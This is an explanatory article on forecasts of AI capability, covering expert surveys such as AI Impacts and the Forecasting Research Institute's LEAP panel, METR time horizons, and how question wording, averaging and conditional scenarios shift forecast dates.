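# Forecasts of AI capability over the next decade and how much they change if progress is fast

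## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and of what will follow from it. AI researchers, economists, company heads and professional forecasters all make them, and their estimates vary widely. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted a year earlier, gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they answer different questions, at different dates, with different ideas of how fast progress will go.

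The pace of AI progress is hard to predict. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems start to speed up AI research.

### Capability, use and economic effect

A forecast may be about what AI can do, how widely people use it, or what that use does to the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute a good deal of confusion to mixing these up. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the researchers checked it. They count a capability as existing as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Use starts when the capability reaches common products and workflows, and the economic effect starts when productivity or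 the labour market changes measurably. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could therefore both be right.

American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electric power into productivity gains across whole sectors. It is unclear whether AI will take as long. It could be faster because cloud software needs no new wiring and a capable enough system might help with its own roll-out. ChatGPT also reached 100 million users within two months, but user counts are weak evidence about the economic lag, because opening a chatbot account is much easier than reorganising an insurance company around AI.

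In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people questions of all these kinds between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant; moderate progress, in which it is an effective collaborator; and rapid progress, in which it is better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists surveyed gave a 61% chance, on average, to moderate or rapid progress. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with about 10% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. They expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in the preceding five years. These answers are compatible because the scenarios describe only capability, and the researchers had reminded participants that regulation, social norms and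 integration problems could delay deployment.

### The main terms

Human-level AI, which surveys call high-level machine intelligence, means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers who gave 2047 for human-level AI gave 2116 for full automation, although one would expect the two to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some delay. But the survey asked when occupations would become "fully automatable", which depends on what machines could do, so a large part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the wording.

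Looser definitions use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition does not require robots, and it allows the system to cost more than the people it outperforms. Forecast dates for AGI can be compared only if they use comparable definitions.

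An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, though the agent may need far less time. The same model has a much shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%. METR keeps a running record of time horizons across models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

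Developers improve models partly by using more computation in training, and since 2010 the training computation of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Better algorithms also get more out of the same computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains a model with four times the computation, using methods that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises eightfold.

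Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. AI systems already contribute to this research by writing code and helping to design experiments. The forecasts would change most if AI did all or nearly all of the research.

### Medians, ranges and disagreement

Forecasters usually give a median and a range. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, or 50th percentile. They think it has an 80% chance of falling between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so about one outcome in five should land outside that range.

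*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a good example of one person's forecast range. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. That estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

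A group of forecasters also has a second kind of spread, disagreement among its members, which people often mistake for each member's own uncertainty. Forecasters can give similar medians even when none of them is confident. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, half of the economists put their median for annual growth up to 2030 between 2% and 3%, while the typical economist's own range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 1% to 4%. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first covers half of the people and the second covers 80% of one person's probability. But when Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the growth forecasts, about five-sixths came from individual uncertainty and only a sixth from disagreement.

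Some survey percentages estimate what share of a panel will choose an answer, not how likely an event is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing group of forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), first presented 23% as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. After a reader objected, it corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to pick the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert could be sure that most panelists will pick another scenario and still answer 23%.

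### Where AI stands, and why the date of a survey matters

As of December 2026, AI agents are very good at work that a computer can check and less good at work that needs judgement. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains in the skills needed for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI, though it had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold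 Since October 2025*, 2026). Performance in everyday work lags behind test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as the task lengths that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work.

A survey from 2025 records what people believed before most of this happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and mostly only company leaders had been too optimistic, though slightly. Forecasts can become outdated even within a few weeks. In a survey that ran from 20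 April to 11 May 2026, the median panelists of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be between three and four hours. METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

The survey behind the 2047 figure appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers had answered it two years earlier, so their answers don't reflect anything that happened after October 2023. The figure could still be right, because a fast year in software engineering is little evidence about robots or about jobs that nobody has tried to automate.

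### Forecasts with an "if" in them

An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including how likely fast and slow progress are. A conditional forecast is about an outcome on the supposition that a stated scenario comes true. The "if" is easy to lose. The date of 2047, for instance, supposes that science continues undisrupted. The median expert in the spring 2026 survey gave 2050 as the year of AGI, but only on condition that most LEAP panelists agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. The median probability for that condition was 80%. Multiplying 80% by one half gives a chance of about 40% for AGI by 2050, and even odds would then come only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from a panel do not combine exactly.)

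The two kinds of forecast fit together in a simple way:

E[Y] = Σ P(scenario) × E[Y given scenario]

Y is the outcome, such as annual growth. E[Y] is its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probability. The sum runs over a set of scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

In an invented case with two scenarios, growth is 2% a year if AI progress is ordinary and 6% if it is fast, and fast progress has a probability of 10%. Expected growth is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4%. Anna raises the probability of fast progress to 30% and gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2%. Ben leaves the probability at 10% but raises his estimate of growth under fast progress to 14%, and also gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14 = 3.2%.

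Anna and Ben now publish the same growth forecast for different reasons, so they will revise it differently in response to news. Each additional percentage point of probability on fast progress adds 0.04 percentage points to Anna's forecast and 0.12 to Ben's. If fast progress became certain, Anna would forecast 6% growth and Ben 14%. A forecast can be sensitive to fast progress because of the probability assigned to that scenario or because of what is expected to happen in it, and you can't tell which from the unconditional forecast alone. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mostly about what happens within a scenario.

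The formula holds for means but not for medians, which are what most surveys publish. Suppose growth has an 85% chance of being exactly 2% and a 15% chance of being exactly 10%. The mean is 3.2% and the median is 2%. If the chance of the fast outcome rises to 40%, the mean rises to 5.2% but the median stays at 2%. The median changes only when that chance passes 50%, and then it jumps to 10%. The median can therefore stay the same between two surveys even if opinion about fast progress has changed a lot. In this example, the 90th percentile does not change either, since it is 10% in both cases.

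The gap between two conditional forecasts also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Karger and colleagues point out that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too. For example, it may have had more investment or looser regulation, either of which would affect growth on its own.

### Asking people, extending trends, modelling causes

Forecasters use three main methods. The first is to ask people, through surveys, standing panels and prediction markets. The second is to extend the trend in a measured quantity, such as training computation or the time horizon. The third is to model causes by identifying what drives progress, putting a number on each driver and calculating the result. Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, for example, used comparisons with the brain to estimate when enough computation would be available for human-level AI, and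 gave a median of around 2050. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson added the feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

Each kind of forecast has an obvious weakness. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. Extrapolating a trend cannot account for a breakthrough or a plateau. A modest change in one uncertain input, such as the brain's computing power, can shift a model's forecast by decades.

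The forecasting methods draw on one another. Cotra's forecast of January 2026 was a judgement, but it started from a trend. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate they would grow from five hours to somewhat under 20 by December. Cotra raised this to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster. Models use measured trends as inputs, and when analysts put newer data into models of this kind, the central estimates moved to around 2030. The models also depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how fast AI can take over the work of human researchers, and these have to be estimated by judgement. Survey participants use trends too. The economists had historical growth figures in front of them as they answered, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this may have pulled the forecasts towards the past.

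The move towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models is a weaker signal than Sarma and colleagues suggest, because the methods are less independent than they assume. One new point on METR's chart can shift a trend line, a model's input and the next round of survey answers. If the chart overstates what agents do in real work, as Naam argues, all of them will be wrong in the same direction.

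## How surveys of AI researchers arrive at dates

The estimate of 2047 for human-level AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 1,714 researchers each gave three numbers. The analysts turned each person's numbers into a probability curve, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable ways of asking the question and averaging the answers give dates decades later.

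### Who takes part

For the 2023 round, the organisers looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people who answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Participants could claim $50. The previous round, in the summer of 2022, went only to authors at two of the conferences, and 738 responded.

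The 85% of invited researchers who did not respond may think differently from those who did. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to this criticism in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that some questions would be about human extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions. Grace also cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which suggests a response rate of around 10% for a mailing list this long.

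Most of Grace's defence is about the extinction questions, where the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as the whole group, which is good evidence that the figure wasn't produced by worried researchers responding in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about dates. Grace reports one clear difference there. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected human-level AI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the estimated date earlier. Senior researchers were also under-represented, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part.

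Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the organisers framed the extinction questions. Wording also affects the dates, and the organisers measured that effect by randomly assigning people different versions of the questions.

### Years or probabilities

Half of the people who got the question on human-level AI had to give the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half had to give the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. A person with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve of probability over time under either framing.

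*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers. When respondents were asked for years, their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, or 2043. When they were asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063. The wording alone therefore shifted the date by about two decades. The same kind of gap appears for single occupations, such as retail salesperson.

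The reason isn't obvious. Perhaps someone asked for the year when something becomes 90% likely has already half accepted that it will happen, while someone asked for a probability can enter 0%. Respondents are also asked for quick answers. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was estimated to take around 15 minutes and asked for people's "current best guesses".

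### From three numbers to one date

To combine the two halves, the analysts need a probability for every year from every respondent, and they have three points each. They fill in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two parameters set the shape of the curve. The analysts choose the parameters that make this sum as small as possible:

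Σ (pₖ − F(tₖ))²

Here pₖ is the respondent's probability for year tₖ, F(tₖ) is the height of the fitted curve in that year, and the sum runs over the three points. The next step is to average the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

F̄(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The headline date is the year t in which F̄(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%. Averaging the respondents' years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of human-level AI, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median 20. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years. When the analysts average probabilities, each of n respondents can change the average by at most 1/n.

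Researchers can disagree widely and still average 50% for 2047, so the average doesn't show that a typical researcher puts the chance at 50%. If three people give 95%, 50% and 5% for that year, the average is 50%, just as it would be if all three had said 50%.

With this method, the estimate for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, and the estimate for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Human-level AI went from 38 years away to 24 in little more than a year. Forecasts for most of the individual tasks that appeared in both rounds also moved earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the rounds is the natural explanation, but the 2023 round also included authors from four more venues, which could account for some of the shift.

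Grace ran the fourth round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as the finding of the most recent large expert survey. The 2024 answers are more recent than the ones behind that date, but they also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

### How much the calculation matters

Adamczewski tested both steps and found that the curve-fitting had little effect. A curve with two parameters can't generally pass through three points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The sum of squares counts this as an error of about ten percentage points, although the chance of the milestone taking longer has fallen from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass through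 all three points, the combined result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is about 22% and the median is 5%. For early years, a few people who give high probabilities pull the mean up. For late years, most people are close to 100%, and a minority who still think the milestone is very unlikely pull the mean down. The mean curve therefore starts rising earlier and approaches 100% later than the median curve. This is especially visible for full automation of labour, where the probabilities people give for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near 100%.

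Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. A third option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers and has some theoretical appeal. It fails here because many respondents' probabilities are at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the whole result.

The other big change in the reanalysis is to pool the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations. The survey defines human-level AI in terms of tasks and full automation of labour in terms of occupations. The original results are from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

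| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, Grace and colleagues | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, Grace and colleagues | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073 comes mainly from the pooling, because Adamczewski's methods give very similar median years when applied to tasks and occupations separately. In the last column, however, the pooled estimate reaches 80% before either of the original curves does. Pooling alone could not produce this result, which arises because the median ignores how far out the most sceptical forecasts are. The range from 2048 to 2103 is too narrow to represent the researchers' full uncertainty.

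Disagreement between respondents is even larger. The middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve rather than only the 50% year, which seems to me the right minimum.

### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about tasks, which produced the 2047 date, or one about occupations, which produced 2116. No respondent contradicted themselves by giving both dates, and because the assignment was random, the gap must come from the questions. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any fitting or averaging. When respondents were asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

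Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only respondents to the tasks version had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents to the occupations version could allow for wars or collapses, but this would push the date back by 69 years only if they thought such events very likely. They also answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may remember more of what a job involves than someone who reads "every task".

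If that is the reason, the later date could be the more considered one. But respondents may instead be picturing today's machines struggling in today's workplaces, and then the earlier date is better. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and Grace lists the inconsistency between wordings among its most serious limitations.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, which is for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations.

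### Do the dates allow for an intelligence explosion?

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, using three versions of the question that each went to about 300 people. In one version, respondents judged the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of the 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

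In the other two versions, respondents assumed that human-level AI exists. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

A large minority of researchers took fast feedback seriously in 2023, and most expected a great acceleration eventually, but they may not have had this in mind when they gave their dates. The date questions did not tell respondents whether to assume acceleration, so each could assume steady progress or not. The two versions that suppose human-level AI are about what happens afterwards, so someone could expect an explosion and still have no reason to give an earlier date for human-level AI itself. The argument about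 research is more relevant to the dates, because AI might take over research before it can do every physical task.

The forecasts for full automation of labour can be roughly checked against those for human-level AI. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of human-level AI by 2043 was 30%. If there is then a 60% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years, the chance of such machines by 2073 is at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Yet among respondents asked for the probability of full automation by 2073, the median answer was 10%. These medians come from different groups, and the 60% might not apply equally to early and late arrivals of human-level AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, respondents who thought about occupations seem not to have accounted for the acceleration that their colleagues expected.

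The direct test would compare the dates given by people who accepted the explosion argument with the dates given by those who rejected it. AI Impacts reports the answers about dates and about the argument separately, but it has published the anonymised data. The test would be weak, because about 87 people rated the argument likely or quite likely, and with random assignment only about 54 of them would have been asked about human-level AI, or about 27 in each framing. With so few people and such widely varying dates, a difference of several years could easily be chance.

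*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and all but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from that automation. They disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. People are probably readier to entertain the idea in an interview about it than in a tick-box survey, so these results don't prove that opinion in the field has changed.

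The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of a milder form of acceleration, in which AI makes as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a median chance of 20% in the next few years, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters were asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The AI Impacts survey lacks this kind of conditional question, which shows how much a forecast depends on a particular capability arriving first.

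In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion between the surveys, and preferences about speed do not show when respondents expect human-level AI.

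## What a standing expert panel expects for 2030 and 2040

A one-off survey can't show whether people change their minds, and nobody will be able to check an answer about 2116 for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to address both problems. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025 and plans to go on for at least three years. Most questions are about things that someone will measure, such as electricity use or a test score, and panelists see in advance how the institute will determine the answers.

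The typical expert on the panel expects AI use to grow several-fold by 2030, but doesn't expect AGI until around the middle of the century. At least one of the panel's median forecasts implies that progress will slow well before 2030.

### The panel and its incentives

By November 2025, when the institute published its first results, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

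For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Their lists for the four fields held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Employees of leading AI companies were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. The organisers reweighted the answers to correct for this, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can only correct for traits that the organisers recorded, and people willing to fill in a forecasting survey every month probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

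The panelists do put in more work than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons. It scores accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a simple example. Someone who reports a probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the person really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

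q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. A person who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 50%. This is a good incentive for questions about next year. It is a weak one for questions about 2040, because the prize is so far away.

### What the panel expected in 2025

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The median economist in the institute's separate survey said about 10%. The median expert also expected AI's share of US electricity to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040, and the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040.

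The panel also forecast AI's mathematical ability. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, the median expert expected the best model to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that a mathematics institute selected in 2000.

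Experts disagreed a lot about that question. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. To compare such disagreement with each expert's own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the pool in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y given expert)] + Var(E[Y given expert])

The first term is the average expert's own uncertainty about the outcome Y, and the second is the disagreement between the experts' expected values. Across all questions that asked for a range, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. In the economists' growth forecasts, disagreement accounted for only a sixth. The share due to disagreement can also be larger for later dates. For AI-assisted work hours, it was 35% for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The middle half of the pooled distribution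 for 2030 ran from about 7% to 35% of hours.

### Who had moved by May 2026

In its spring 2026 survey, the institute again asked how important AI will be in 2040, a question from its first survey. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

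The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new members can't explain the change. The experts' average rose only slightly after nine months of fast progress, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among all participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The experts still thought a technology of the century was the most likely outcome, though they put a 35% chance on the two levels above it.

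Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half of the gap. In 2025, where the two groups differed, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than experts, but by May 2026 they expected some milestones sooner. Their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. For AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd later found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than experts had, which suggests that they had more to correct.

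Forecasters on Metaculus, an open forecasting website, gave much earlier dates. In February 2026 they expected "weakly general" AI by February 2028 and "general AI" by July 2033, according to Futures of Intelligence (2026). Metaculus uses its own criteria, so the gap of about 17 years between 2033 and 2050 partly reflects different definitions. Still, the median LEAP expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100.

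### How many panelists will say "rapid"?

The panel's best-known question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Experts estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what has happened. In 2025 the average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

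Yarrow Bouchard was the reader who objected, in November 2025, when the institute presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out why the wording matters. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share b will choose it anyway. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

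s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In a version of titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% probability (p). They expect 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens (a) and 20% to report it by mistake if it doesn't (b). The panelist's best answer is then 36%, well above their own probability of rapid progress. The formula can also be used to work out a panelist's probability from their answer. With the same a and b, an answer of 23% implies a probability of only about 4%. But if only 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress, and nobody would report it by mistake, the same answer implies about 38%.

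Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question runs to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, but if most did, the institute's original wording would be close to what they meant.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives the organisers something to score. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the format is useful even with a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens, because that person can still predict sensibly what others will say. Karger also argued that the error does not greatly affect the main findings, since each is supported by several pieces of evidence.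 titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions are about AI progress in general. titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability directly and add a second question that the institute can score. This would take panelists little time and remove most of the ambiguity.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while Metaculus forecasters, whom Bouchard considers optimistic, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who thinks even the slow scenario goes too far can still choose it as the best match, so the 28% also covers every slower future. But the description could still have made fast progress seem more normal. Other panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, so panelists read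 the same text very differently.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid worlds

Later surveys used the same scenarios as conditions, which avoids the voting problem. Panelists assume slow or rapid progress up to 2030 and forecast what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which was about risks and ran in May and June 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which was about benefits and ran from 16 June to 7 July. The table shows the median expert's answers.

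| Outcome | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | – | 0.08% | 1% |
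| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses in the next few years, even for outcomes many decades later. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

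The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are more restrained. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, even though AI in that scenario outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Growth in poorer countries is expected to rise less, from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6% in 2050. Forecasters expect people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most medians for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress.

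### Forecasts about AI research, and the reasons behind them

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in November and December 2025. The institute asked about AI research and development because some experts believe that AI could cause an explosion in capabilities by improving AI, but few of the answers look like forecasts of an explosion. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040, which is growth of nearly 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year afterwards. Large data centres would have a capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024 and within the range that the International Energy Agency had projected. The share of new hires with a year's experience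 or less at the biggest technology companies would stay near its low of 7% until 2040.

In a much more radical answer, the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with no more than five employees each would have reported a valuation of $10 billion. It's hard to see how so few people could run such companies unless AI did nearly all of the work.

The coding forecast proved too low almost immediately. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute had published these forecasts. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the median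 expert had still expected models to take five years to reach 33%. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

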